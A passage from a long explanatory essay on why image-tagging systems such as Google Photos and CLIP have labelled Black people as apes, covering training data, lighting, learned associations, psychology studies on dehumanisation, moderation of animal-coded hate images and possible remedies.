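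*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is a general weakness of the field. It says that image classifiers were making far fewer mistakes than before, but that the remaining ones were "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic". Google's 2013 tagger followed the design of a contest winner that used the standard formula, so it very probably had the same weakness, although this is an inference.

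It is difficult to train a classifier to avoid serious mistakes by penalizing them more heavily. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) examined two methods that do this and found that they lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding many mild ones. If a model makes ten mistakes, two of them serious, and then makes ten more mild ones, its average severity falls even though it still makes the same two serious mistakes. These methods often measure severity by how far apart two classes are in a tree of categories. In a tree based on biology, humans and gorillas are close together, so labeling a person a gorilla would count as one of the mildest mistakes.

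The software would need another source of information about which mistakes people find degrading. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that people would have to explain its errors to it, and that this would take "thousands or millions of examples". None of this explains the racial pattern, because cross-entropy also gives no extra penalty for labelling a white man "seal".

### Too few photos of Black people

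Two former Google employees told The New York Times in 2023 that the collection Google used for training had too few photos of Black people, so the software had little training on darker skin. Both had worked on the technology and were well placed to know, but the newspaper did not name them or report how many photos there were.

A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training pictures is a plausible cause of these errors, because training lowers the total error across all pictures. If the class "person" has 5,000 training pictures and 250 of them show people with dark skin, an adjustment that corrects 40 of those 250 but misclassifies 50 of the other 4,750 is likely to raise the total error. The finished network might get a fifth of the dark-skinned people wrong and only 1% of the rest, and still be right 98% of the time.

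The contents of the other classes matter just as much. If the collection also has 5,000 pictures of gorillas, then a dark face in the training data belongs to a gorilla 20 times as often as to a person. Darkness becomes a handy clue that works on the training pictures and fails badly on a Black woman at a concert. With 2,500 dark-skinned people in the "person" class, the ratio would be two to one, and the network would have to rely more on the shape of the face. (All these numbers except the 5,000 pictures per class, which Rosenberg reported, are invented.)

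Metz describes a case at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a pornography filter in 2017. The company trained it on thousands of pictures from pornography sites and thousands of innocuous stock photos. The people in the stock photos were mostly white and those in the pornography were not, so the filter was learning to treat Black people as pornographic. Deborah Raji, a young Black employee, noticed the problem. Metz gives no error rate, so this too is an insider's account rather than a measurement. But it shows that an overall shortage of pictures of Black people doesn't fully explain these errors. The shortage here was in the innocuous photos, so adding more pictures of Black people from the pornography sites would have made the filter worse.

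Researchers have measured the imbalance for models like CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used automatic classifiers to label the apparent race and gender of nearly 200 million people in the smaller LAION collection. About 28% appeared White, roughly four times as many as appeared Black, and more than half had no clear race label. The exact shares are uncertain because two people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other, and about as often with the race classifier.

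Even at a ratio of four to one, the collection had around 14 million pictures of Black people, who were the second-largest group. If scarcity alone produced ape labels, East Asian and Latino faces should have received more of them than Black faces did, but in OpenAI's test of CLIP they received far fewer. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection, which it has not published, but that collection is unlikely to have many more East Asian faces than Black ones. Scarcity seems to cause these errors only in combination with something else, such as a resemblance in colour or an insulting association.

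Meta's table supports the same conclusion. The two networks that learned from ImageNet had the same pictures, but their rates for lighter-skinned women were 6.0% and 0.2%, so the difference came from the labels or the training method built around them. Goyal and colleagues found that using more pictures helped somewhat. Networks that learned without labels from a billion Instagram pictures gave faces fewer harmful labels than those that learned from a million. But a network that learned without labels from ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures did at least as well as the best of them.

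### Dark skin and the camera

In 2015 Zunger gave a different explanation. He tweeted that problems can come from obscured faces and from the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) reported that faces in Alciné's pictures were partly obscured.

A digital photo usually records brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. In a dim concert crowd, a pale face might cover the levels from 60 to 180, while a dark face covers those from 10 to 40. That leaves 30 levels instead of 120 to show the edges of the nose, lips and eyelids, and file compression may blur some of those. The network then has to classify an outline and a dark patch, which human and ape faces share, without much of the detail that distinguishes them.

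According to the Social Science Research Council, film laboratories adjusted their colours to reference pictures of white women, including the "Shirley card" that Kodak created in the mid-1950s, so darker-skinned people often came out underexposed. A digital camera can produce much the same result if it sets its exposure for the whole scene or for the palest face in it.

Researchers have measured how brightness affects a different kind of software, face recognition, which compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) examined pictures from a real operation. Even though the photography was controlled, African-American faces were darker on average than Caucasian ones, and only 24% of the African-American men's pictures and 28% of the women's fell within a key range of brightness. When both pictures in a pair were too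 dark or too bright, the software was more likely to mistake two people for one.

In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a racial gap brightness could explain. Software scored pairs of photos of the same woman, and they measured how far the scores for African-American women were from those for Caucasian women. Choosing photos with balanced brightness improved scores for both groups and shrank the gap by up to 57.6%, which left more than two-fifths of it even in the best case.

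No one seems to have run the equivalent test on a tagger with animal labels. AlgorithmWatch's test with cartoon characters comes closest. Kayser-Bril reports that a dark overlay on the skin was usually enough to change a human label to an animal one. Poor exposure can't be the cause, because no camera was involved, but a dark overlay does reduce contrast within a drawing, much as dim light does within a photo.

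### Which account of Google Photos is right?

Zunger's explanation and the former employees' are usually told separately, but they seem to conflict. Zunger reportedly wrote in a later essay, "Asking the Right Questions About AI", that the training data had included people of many races and colours, whereas the former employees said it didn't include enough Black people.

Both statements could be true, because a collection can include people of every race and still have only 250 dark-skinned faces in 5,000. The two causes also make each other worse. A network trained on few Black faces would be least accurate on the badly lit ones, though it could have learned to recognise even those as people if it had been trained on thousands of them.

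Both accounts have weaknesses. Zunger was senior, spoke under his own name and had asked to see Alciné's data, but he was defending his employer's product and tweeted his explanation within about two days, while Google was still working on fixes. The former employees had less reason to protect Google, but they were anonymous and spoke eight years later. By then, "too few photos of Black people" had become the standard explanation for this kind of failure, which might have influenced what they remembered.

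Google could have settled the matter with the original model and a few days' work. These are the results one would expect if only one of the two causes had been at work:

| Test | If the cause was too few photos of Black people | If the cause was lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten Alciné's concert photos and run the model again | Most stay under "Gorillas" | Most leave "Gorillas" |
| Run the model on well-lit portraits of Black people | Ape labels still turn up | Ape labels almost vanish |
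| Run it on white people in very dim light | Few ape labels | More ape labels than in good light |
| Retrain it with many more well-lit photos of Black people | Errors fall sharply | Errors in dim light continue |

It would also have helped to know how many dark-skinned people were in the "person" class, and how often the earlier version labelled white people "dog" or "seal". If it labelled one white face in a thousand "seal" and one Black face in a thousand "gorilla", then it failed both groups equally often, and the difference was in how much the label hurt. If it made the error with Black faces fifty times as often, Zunger's comparison would be misleading, but his tweets are compatible with either case.

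### Associations from the web

The word "gorilla" is a racist insult as well as the name of an animal, and models like CLIP learn from text that people wrote on the web.

CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so any captions that insult Black people by calling them apes will make it associate pictures of Black people slightly more with the word "ape". It may also learn the association indirectly, by linking words that often appear in the same abuse of Black people, even if no single picture has both words in its caption. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or anyone labelling pictures.

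The study of LAION-400M found unequal associations in the captions. It compared the people in pictures whose captions used any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole collection. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher in those pictures than in the whole collection, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

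The researchers also tested how strongly models learn such patterns from their training data, but they could do so only for gender. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, they calculated how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then measured whether CLIP models trained on the collection placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on which pictures they used to probe the model. So if a word mostly accompanied women in the data, the model usually placed it closer to pictures of women.

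The 60–70% figure describes how well one pattern predicts another across a list of words, for gender alone. It doesn't mean that 60–70% of all bias in such models came from the data, though people sometimes quote it that way. The researchers tried race as well, but too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White, and they called the results inconclusive. They also didn't count how often captions called people apes, which would matter most here.

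Race might not follow this pattern as neatly. In Birhane and colleagues' audit, the large model trained on this same collection labelled at least 79% of the Asian men "suspicious person", although the captions link East Asian people with crime words less than average. The phrase may not behave like the 63 words, and the audit's police-style portraits are unusual pictures, but counting words in captions would not have predicted that result.

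The most direct evidence of an association with apes is in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, published in 2021. A neuron is a unit in a network that produces a number, which rises when the picture contains certain things. OpenAI's researchers searched for the pictures that made each neuron in a version of CLIP respond most. One neuron responded to Spider-Man, whether as a costumed actor, a drawing or the written word "spider". Another, number 1257, responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The researchers compared it to the earlier photo-tagging incidents, which they called unacceptable.

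OpenAI found this neuron by examining CLIP itself, which nobody outside Google could do with Photos. The finding doesn't explain why the neuron responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It might do so because web text associates them, or simply because both have dark faces. OpenAI's announcement describes no test that would distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't report how much the neuron affects the labels CLIP assigns.

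### A racist association or poor vision?

A model that has learned a racist association between dark skin and the word "gorilla" would be more likely to choose that label even for a sharp, well-lit portrait. A model that can't detect enough detail to recognise a person labels them as an animal because that is the closest match. Better light or a clearer view of the face would help the second model but do little for the first.

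Software can work poorly on Black people's faces without having learned to associate Black people with apes. In 2016 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-tracking software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested commercial services that guess a person's sex. These services could answer only "male" or "female", so they had no insulting label to learn. Metz reports that they were wrong about 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for dark-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong 21% of the time and IBM's 35%.

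Google Photos in 2015 looks more like a case of poor vision, if its tagger resembled the 2013 one. That kind of tagger never processes the word "gorilla". If an engineer had renamed the class "number 417" before training, the software would have made exactly the same mistakes. Refinery29 also noted that after Google's fix, the app still did not identify Alciné and his friend as humans, which is what one would expect if it had failed to recognise people in the picture at all. (It would also fit an app that had no "person" label to show.)

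The classifier could still have learned a racist association from its training pictures. Google collected them from the web, so a photo of a Black person posted as a racist joke might have ended up among the gorilla pictures. Kayser-Bril also raises the possibility that people who labelled training pictures used racist tropes on purpose. There is no evidence that either happened at Google, and he concludes that outsiders can't identify the causes without an independent audit.

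Poor vision probably also caused the Nest camera's error, since security cameras often film people from a distance and at night. Flickr's tags could have come from either poor vision or an association. Of the product errors, Facebook's "Primates" prompt could most easily have come from an association alone, because it may not have involved image recognition.

CLIP could have both problems. The neuron and the web captions make a learned association likely, but animal labels dropped sharply when researchers added "a photo of a", which suggests that any association was too weak to persist when the wording changed. One could test for an association by checking whether CLIP's vector for "gorilla" is closer to its vector for "Black man" than to its vector for "White man". Poor lighting could not explain such a result, because the test uses no photos.

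### Why nobody noticed

The former Google employees also blamed a shortage of testers, but who the testers were may have mattered more than how many there were. In 2021, Black people still held a low single-digit percentage of technical and management jobs at Google and Apple.

Suppose one Black user in 200 would find an album called "Gorillas" in their photo library, and Google asked 500 employees to test the app, 2% of them Black. The chance that at least one of those ten Black testers would find such an album is about 5%. Doubling the number of testers raises the chance to only 10%, while keeping 500 testers but making 20% of them Black raises it to 39%. The inputs are invented, and white testers with Black friends could have found the error too, since the album Alciné found mostly contained photos of a friend. But the example shows how a company could test an app on hundreds of people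 and see nothing wrong.

The bias in the training pictures at Clarifai was obvious to Raji but not to her colleagues. Metz says this was because the people choosing the data were mostly white men. This is one example, and partly his interpretation, but Raji and her colleagues were looking at the same pictures.

Standard measurements could also have missed the error. Google's 2013 team launched only the classes with the most reliable labels. One way to measure reliability is precision, the share of photos given a label for which that label is correct. Suppose a test set has 1,000 gorillas and 10,000 people. If the tagger correctly labels 900 of the gorillas and mislabels one person as a gorilla, the precision of "gorilla" is 99.9%, and the class looks safe to launch.

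Personal photo libraries contain far more people and hardly any gorillas. Among 10 million family photos, 100 might show gorillas and 5 million might show people. The same tagger, with the same error rates, would correctly tag 90 photos of gorillas and wrongly tag 500 photos of people as gorillas. About 85% of its "gorilla" tags would be on photos of people. Test pictures and users' photos can differ in how often each subject appears, and this can do more damage than differences in how the subjects look.

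Checking the list of words wouldn't have helped much either. Goyal and colleagues note that an earlier effort to find unsafe labels in ImageNet had marked "gorilla" as safe, because it is the correct word for a picture of a gorilla. A reviewer has to imagine the word applied to a photo of a person to see the problem.

Google may have had a warning, however. If Zunger's tweets about dogs and seals were right, people at the company already knew that its software could label a person as an animal. Apparently nobody went on to ask which animal label it would give a Black person.

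## In what sense does a wrong label dehumanise?

One argument against calling these errors dehumanising is that a tagger has no beliefs about who counts as human. It assigns "gorilla", one class among many, by comparing scores, without malice or any knowledge of the word's history. Taggers also make similar mistakes with white people, whom Google's software reportedly used to label as dogs and seals. Someone who holds this view can agree that Google Photos failed badly in 2015 and still think "dehumanise" is the wrong word for an unintended failure.

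Whether "dehumanise" is the wrong verb depends on what it means. Bender uses the word for three things: a state of mind in which someone fails to see another person as fully human, an act that expresses this or otherwise implies that a person isn't fully human, and the experience of being treated this way. Software can't have the state of mind, and Bender would agree, since she argues in the same paper that language models have no communicative intent. But an album called "Gorillas" implies that the woman in it isn't human, whatever anyone at Google thought, and Alciné and his friend had the experience Bender describes.

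A tag can imply something about a person even if nobody chose it, because people rely on tags as descriptions. They do so because most tags are right. If a machine printed random letters that happened to spell an insult, few people would take offence, since they would have no reason to read the letters as a description. But the app that tagged Alciné's photos "Gorillas" had correctly recognised his brother's graduation in other photos, so he had every reason to read "Gorillas" as a description too.

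Corvi and colleagues use speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things, to separate intention from harm. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words and also a request, and if somebody passes the salt, that is its effect. Corvi and colleagues locate representational harm in the effects of an output, particularly whether it helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy, such as one based on race. They wrote about systems that generate language, but a tag is also a short text, and it can have a bad effect that nobody intended.

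They also hold that the entrenching happens as soon as the system produces the output. That is hard to accept for tags. Flickr stored automatic tags for a couple of years without showing them, and an "ape" tag that nobody could see can't have changed anyone's beliefs or hurt anyone's feelings. The harm more plausibly begins when someone sees the tag.

Whether a reader takes an animal label as an insult depends on how people have used the comparison in the past, not on the animal alone. *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa* describes how settlers associated baboons with vermin, and how comparing Black people to baboons became a racist insult there. Yet for the Ncube the baboon was an ancestral totem, and the San gave it an almost human place in their cosmology.

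The label "seal" on a photo of a white man has no comparable history, so a tagger that mislabelled Black and white people equally often would still degrade only Black people.

The reply has a weak spot, though. It seems to require readers who know the history, and many people may not.

### The experiments on Black people and apes

The psychologists Phillip Atiba Goff, Jennifer Eberhardt and two colleagues ran the six studies in *Not yet human* to test whether Americans associate Black people with apes even if they have never heard the comparison.

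In the first study, 121 male students at Stanford watched a screen on which pictures flashed for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. A third of the students got Black men's faces, a third got white men's faces, and the rest got a meaningless drawing. All the students then had to identify animals in line drawings that began as visual noise and became clearer over 41 half-second frames.

| What flashed beforehand | Frames needed to identify apes | Frames needed to identify other animals |
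|---|---|---|
| Black faces | 20.2 | 23.4 |
| Meaningless drawing | 22.8 | About the same |
| White faces | 26.2 | 22.9 |

The students who had been shown Black faces recognised apes about 1.3 seconds sooner than those shown no faces, and three seconds sooner than those shown White faces. More than half of the three-second gap came from the White faces slowing people down, which the researchers had not predicted. White and non-White students gave similar results, although only seven of the 121 students were Black. Students' scores on a questionnaire about racism made no difference.

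Two more studies reversed the test. White students saw flashes of apes or of a jumbled drawing, and then a Black face and a white face side by side. They then had to spot a dot where one of the faces had been. After the apes, they found the dot faster where the Black face had been. The same happened when an Asian face replaced the white one, so the students weren't simply reacting to any group other than their own. But the results came from 58 and 49 people, divided into four conditions, and each person did the dot test only once.

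The fourth study used only words. Sixty-five white male students at Pennsylvania State University sorted typically Black and typically white names while also sorting the names of apes and big cats with the same two keys. They were faster when Black names shared a key with apes than with big cats. Associations with violence or Africa can't easily explain this, because people in a pre-test had linked both more strongly to big cats than to apes. Only 9% of the students said they were aware of a stereotype that Black people are like apes, while 94% said they were aware of a stereotype that Black people are violent.

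In the fifth study, 115 white male students were shown flashes of words related to apes or to big cats and then watched a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect. A mug shot at the start led them to believe the suspect was either Black or white. They rated how justified the violence was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Suspect | After ape words | After big-cat words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.88 | 2.90 |
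| White | 2.86 | 3.13 |

The ape words raised the rating by about one point for the Black suspect and did not significantly change it for the white one.

The last study left the laboratory. The researchers took 153 murder cases from Philadelphia in which the jury could impose a death sentence, and counted words such as "savage", "hunt" and "prowl" in the local newspaper's coverage. Black defendants received 8.5 such words on average and white defendants 2.2. Among Black defendants, the average was 12.7 for those sentenced to death and 6.2 for those who were spared. (The paper's abstract speaks of men being "executed by the state", but the study analysed sentencing.)

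People find this study the most shocking, but it is among the weakest. Only 15 of the defendants were white. The list of supposedly apelike words includes "pounce", "howl" and "stampede", which suggest cats, wolves and cattle at least as readily as apes, although for each word, more than half of a panel of 24 readers thought of an ape or monkey when they read it in context. A gruesome murder is also likely to lead to both lurid language and a death sentence. The researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime, but a severity score is unlikely to capture everything about a crime that leads a reporter to call it "savage".

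### How well have the results held up?

No one seems to have directly replicated the six studies. This matters most for the ones that used hidden flashes, because several well-known experiments of this type from the same period failed to replicate when other psychologists repeated them with larger samples. All the participants were male students, and nearly all of those in the later studies were about 19.

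The best large-scale evidence is on a related question, whether people associate "human" more with some racial groups than with others. *All Human Groups Are Human* (Morehouse, Maddox and Banaji, 2021) reported two studies with 16,518 participants, and the later *All human social groups are human* (2023) reported 13 experiments with 61,377. Both papers used the same kind of sorting test, but with the categories "human" and "animal". White participants said that all groups were equally human, yet they associated "human" more with white people than with Black, Hispanic or Asian people.

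This supports the general idea that people can hold such associations without endorsing them. It is much weaker evidence for a specific link with apes, because white participants showed the bias against three groups and the categories did not single out apes. The results also differ on who has the bias. White and non-white students responded alike in Goff's first study, whereas Morehouse and colleagues found that non-white Americans associated "human" more equally with white people and their own group. But people who belonged to neither of the two groups in a test still favoured white people, according to AFP's *Harvard study finds implicit racial bias* (2023).

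*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* questions the theory that people harm others because they regard them as less than human, and proposes another explanation for why people call outsiders animals. If this criticism is right, an ape label could still be a grave insult, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a step towards violence.

### From the laboratory to the photo album

None of these experiments involved software, so they can't explain why a tagger makes the error. They do help the argument about history, which is weakest for readers who don't know that history and so may not recognise the insult. If the fourth study is right, people can absorb the association without learning where it came from, so the label may still fit a pattern already in these readers' minds.

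The fifth study most resembles what happens in a photo app. Its eight ape words included "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", the three apes in OpenAI's label list, and "primate", which Facebook's prompt used in the plural. If flashing these words can make people more tolerant of violence against a Black man, a product that displays one of them with a Black man's picture might have a similar effect.

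But the study didn't test whether visible labels make users more prejudiced. Its participants never noticed the words, whereas a Google Photos user can read the label "Gorillas" and reject it. Many people who saw Alciné's screenshot were angry with Google, and anger might cancel or even reverse the effect. Researchers could test this by showing volunteers the same album under the heading "Gorillas", "Seals" or "Concert" and then asking them to judge an unrelated case, but nobody seems to have done so. Although we don't need an experiment to know that ape labels insult people, the claim that they also make users more prejudiced is a reasonable worry rather than a finding.

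### Four kinds of representational harm

Katzman and colleagues distinguish four ways a tagger can harm a social group. The last column adds a case from the products and models already described.

| Harm | Meaning | Their example | Related case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a group as natural and fixed, with members one can identify by sight | Sorting people into two genders by appearance | OpenAI's 14 race-and-gender labels for FairFace |
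| Stereotyping | Repeating an over-general belief about a group | "Nurse" on pictures of female doctors | "Criminal" on portraits of Black men |
| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect | "Costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes | "Gorillas" in Google Photos |
| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or what matters to it | "People", "walking" and "street" for a suffragist march | No "person" tag on a portrait |

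Katzman and colleagues class the Google error as demeaning. It may also have been erasing, if the app failed to recognise that there was a person in the photos.

The Facebook prompt was demeaning for the same reason, and it also resembles the suffragist example. Many viewers thought the Daily Mail's video was about racism, but Facebook's software classified it as being about primates. Deleting the word "Primates" would have removed the insult, but the video would still have lacked a topic that reflected what happened in it.

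Katzman and colleagues regard all four as harms to a group's standing, not to individuals. This fits Flickr, where anyone could see the tag on William's portrait, better than it fits Google Photos. Alciné's album was private, and if he had deleted it without telling anyone, it is hard to see how the label would have lowered the standing of Black people. It would still have hurt him. Bender's third sense of dehumanisation, the experience of the person being dehumanised, covers that injury better than the taxonomy does.

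### When preventing one harm causes another

Katzman and colleagues point out that two ways of fixing a tagger can conflict: removing risky words so that it doesn't demean people, and making sure the right words exist and appear so that it doesn't erase them. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

"Gorilla" is an easy case by this standard because apes are not a social group, so blocking the word denies hardly anyone recognition. Blocking "baboon" would hide the totem of the Ncube, but they could find their pictures another way. The conflict is much greater for words that describe people. A company that removes every racial label avoids sorting people by appearance, but its software will then describe a civil rights march as a crowd in a street.

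The problem is worse for blind readers, who can't check the picture for themselves. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) studied the software that Facebook uses to describe photos to blind people. The fear of another "gorilla" error helped to justify high confidence thresholds, so the software leaves out whatever it is unsure of. Suppose, using invented percentages, that raising the threshold removes "person" from 5% of pictures of light-skinned people and 20% of pictures of dark-skinned people, because the software is less certain about the latter. Insulting labels would become rarer, but the change would also remove dark-skinned people from the descriptions four times as often as light-skinned people. Katzman and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the use: a social media company might prefer to lose some tags, while the makers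 of a tool for blind people might decide that erasure is worse.

### Portraits without a person

A tagger can also fail to identify someone as human without labelling them an animal. Haslam's *Dehumanization* distinguishes an animalistic form, which likens people to animals, from a mechanistic form, which likens them to objects or machines. *Person, Human, Neither* looked for the mechanistic form. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues ran six commercial taggers on the 597 portraits of the Chicago Face Database and counted how many got a tag such as "person", "human" or "people".

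Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers tagged every portrait "person". IBM's Watson left one portrait without a humanness tag, Imagga's tagger left eight and Clarifai's left 12. Google's left 492, or 82%, a rate calculated from the counts in the conference poster.

| Group | Portraits | No humanness tag from Google | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latina women | 56 | 56 | 100% |
| Asian women | 57 | 56 | 98% |
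| White women | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Black women | 104 | 91 | 88% |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 | 77% |
| Black men | 93 | 68 | 73% |
| White men | 93 | 64 | 69% |
| Latino men | 52 | 31 | 60% |

The large gap is between women, at 94%, and men, at 70%. For Google, Black women's portraits had the lowest error rate of any group of women, although the poster states that their error rates were the highest. They had the highest number of errors, 91, because the database contains more Black women than members of any other group. The poster's statement holds for Imagga, where five of the eight untagged portraits showed Black women, and for Watson, which missed only one portrait, of a Black woman. For Clarifai, white women had the highest rate, with five of 90.

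The poster doesn't support the claim that Google's tagger was less likely to tag Black people than others as human. For men and women combined, it left out the tag for 81% of Black people and 82% of white people.

It's also doubtful that the missing tags show Google's software failed to recognise people at all, since it tagged 482 of the 492 portraits "face". Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ran the same six services on the same database and printed the tags for three of the women in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*. Google's service returned ten tags for each woman, nearly all of them parts of the head, such as "chin", "jaw" and "forehead". The Black woman's list included "human neck". If the service stopped after ten tags, "person" may have come eleventh. The gap between women and men might then mean only that women's portraits got more tags for facial features.

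A list of body parts is an odd way to describe a woman, and someone searching for "person" wouldn't find her, but leaving out the word is different from denying that she is a person. Only Clarifai's tagger went that far, by tagging two portraits "no person". Both showed Black people, apparently a woman and a man. The tag is useful for a landscape, but on a portrait it is a literal denial of the subject's humanity.

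Two portraits are very little evidence of a racial pattern. A third of the people in the database are Black, so two portraits picked at random would both show Black people about 11% of the time. The software was also inconsistent, since it tagged both portraits "face", and the poster's totals imply that it tagged both "people" too.

### Animal pictures made on purpose

People also use animals to insult groups deliberately, as Nazi propagandists did when they drew Jews as rats. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated examples on TikTok in which monkeys and gorillas stand for Black people. One example, which mocked Black women with a gorilla in a pink wig, had 3.9 million views before it was removed.

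Whoever made the TikTok video intended the insult and is to blame for it in a way that no tagger can be, and Black viewers learn from it that somebody holds them in contempt. But the joke works only because its audience connects gorillas with Black people, and the same connection makes the accidental label hurtful. The two cases also present different problems for software. Google Photos put the wrong word on a picture of a person, whereas the TikTok video shows only an animal, and a moderation system has to work out which people it stands for.

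Chu and colleagues tested how well current systems do this. They took 65 hateful scenes from the message board 4chan and Wikimedia Commons, and had image generators redraw them with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a popular toy monster. The generators produced a picture for 92% of the requests, and human reviewers judged 96% of those pictures hateful. The researchers then ran five detectors on 4,370 of the pictures.

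| Detector | Share of hateful pictures it caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 28.0% |

Two other moderation services had already been excluded because they missed all 30 Wikimedia originals, which showed people. So animals are not the only weakness, but they make the task harder. Chu and colleagues had Gemini describe each picture in words and judge the description, which caught 69% of the hateful pictures in a slightly smaller set. Adding a step that replaced the animals in the description with people raised this to 93%, with three false alarms among 3,650 harmless pictures.

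That remedy works because each scene chosen for the study is hateful through its setting, clothing or props, and remains hateful when people replace the animals. The study included no apes, and with apes the animal itself is often the insult. If a woman replaced the gorilla in the TikTok video, the description might mention nothing worse than a woman in a pink wig. The method did well on cats and pigs, but it could therefore miss the comparison of people to apes, which has the longest racist history.

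## What can a developer do besides removing the label?

Blocking the label "gorilla" immediately stops the classifier from applying it to people, but it also removes the label from photos of real gorillas, and people can still be labeled "dog" or "mammal". A developer who wants to keep animal labels can try to reduce these errors by changing the training pictures or improving the label set. The developer can also add rules to catch the remaining errors before users see them. Companies have published almost nothing about how well these measures work in their products, so most of the evidence comes from research models.

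### More pictures of dark-skinned people

Two former Google employees blamed the 2015 error on too few training photos of Black people, so the obvious remedy is to add more. This would stop a network from treating darkness as a sign of a gorilla, and well-lit photos would also capture more detail in each face. But users take photos in dim places, such as concerts and birthday parties, so the training set needs some dim photos of people too.

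The choice of training pictures can greatly affect how well a network tells dark-skinned people apart. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Meta's researchers took about 3,000 faces, had each network find the most similar face in another collection, and checked whether the two people had the same gender. This table shows how often the genders matched.

| How the network learned | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
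|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures with labels | 58.2% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet pictures without labels | 50.3% | 71.6% |
| A billion Instagram pictures without labels, same size of network | 78.2% | 93.7% |
| The same, larger network | 90.3% | 96.8% |

The two same-size networks that learned without labels used much the same training method, so the pictures probably explain most of the difference between them. Switching from ImageNet to random Instagram pictures from 192 countries raised the result for darker-skinned women by 28 points.

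Animal labels followed a different pattern. They almost vanished in the larger Instagram network, the clearest published reduction of the error, but were nearly as rare in the network that learned from ImageNet without labels. The training method therefore seems to have mattered more than the pictures.

Those tests used close-ups of faces. Goyal and colleagues also tested the networks on about 44,000 people in everyday scenes. There, networks trained on Instagram pictures tended to give harmful labels most often, whatever the training method. A developer who tested only on portraits could therefore choose the wrong pictures for training.

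### Google's face scans in 2019

To get more pictures of dark-skinned people for the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone, Google hired the staffing agency Randstad, whose contractors offered people $5 gift cards. Kahn (2019) reports in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* that the contractors invited people to play a "selfie game", such as following a dot on a phone's screen, while the phone captured their faces.

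The New York Daily News exposed the project that October. Unnamed workers told the paper that Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and claim that the phone wasn't recording. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) summarises these claims, including one former worker's account that the contractors in Atlanta looked for homeless Black people because they were less likely to speak to the media.

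Accounts differ on who gave that order. Kahn wrote that some workers blamed Google's managers, but The New York Times reported that the source for the Atlanta story said no Google manager was present. Google's executives told colleagues that they had instructed the contractors to be "truthful and transparent". Google suspended the research and in November admitted that the project had broken company rules, according to The Star's *Google admits ‘dark skin’ face scan project violated internal policy* (2019). 11Alive, an Atlanta broadcaster, reported that Google was changing how it gathered such data.

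The project was supposed to make the phone work equally well for people with dark skin, but its contractors reportedly deceived some of those people to do it. IBM had made a related mistake earlier that year when it took pictures from Flickr and other public sites, without asking the people in them, to give researchers a more diverse set of a million faces.

Some critics rejected the aim as well as the method. Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the campaign group MediaJustice, argued that nobody should make face recognition easier to use against people of colour (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*). This objection is weaker for a photo tagger, which only has to recognise that someone is a person, not who they are. But a company could use the same pictures for both purposes, so the people who supply them need to know how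 they will be used.

### Words that fit people

Improving the label set takes much less work than collecting new pictures, at least with CLIP. OpenAI's experiment with the label "child" is the best evidence that it works. A sensible list would include "person", "man", "woman", "baby", "child" and "elderly person", and perhaps "person wearing a mask" or "person in face paint". With an older tagger, each new label needs its own training pictures, so the developer has to think of it before training.

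More specific labels for people can introduce new errors. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) tested a small version of CLIP on pictures of people in 52 roles, mostly jobs and hobbies. The model recognised dancers 22 percentage points more often if they looked stereotypically female, and gardeners 16 points more often if they looked stereotypically male. A classifier with many occupation labels but no plain "person" label might avoid labelling a woman "gorilla" but give her the wrong job.

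A list that works in English can also fail when translated. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested multilingual models related to CLIP in ten languages and found elevated rates of non-human labels in Xhosa and Persian, which it attributed to a mismatch between the test and the models' vocabulary. If a model represents the Xhosa word for "person" poorly, adding that word to the list won't help much. An app therefore needs to be tested in every language it supports.

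### A stricter threshold for "gorilla"

A tagger doesn't need the same threshold for every label. Suppose it has narrowed a photo down to either a person or a gorilla, and the developer judges a wrong "gorilla" tag to be 10,000 times as bad as a missing one. Let *p* be the probability that the photo shows a person. Showing the tag has an expected cost of 10,000*p*, and hiding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because hiding it does harm only if the animal really is a gorilla. The software should show the tag only if

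$$10{,}000\,p < 1-p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{1}{10{,}001}$$

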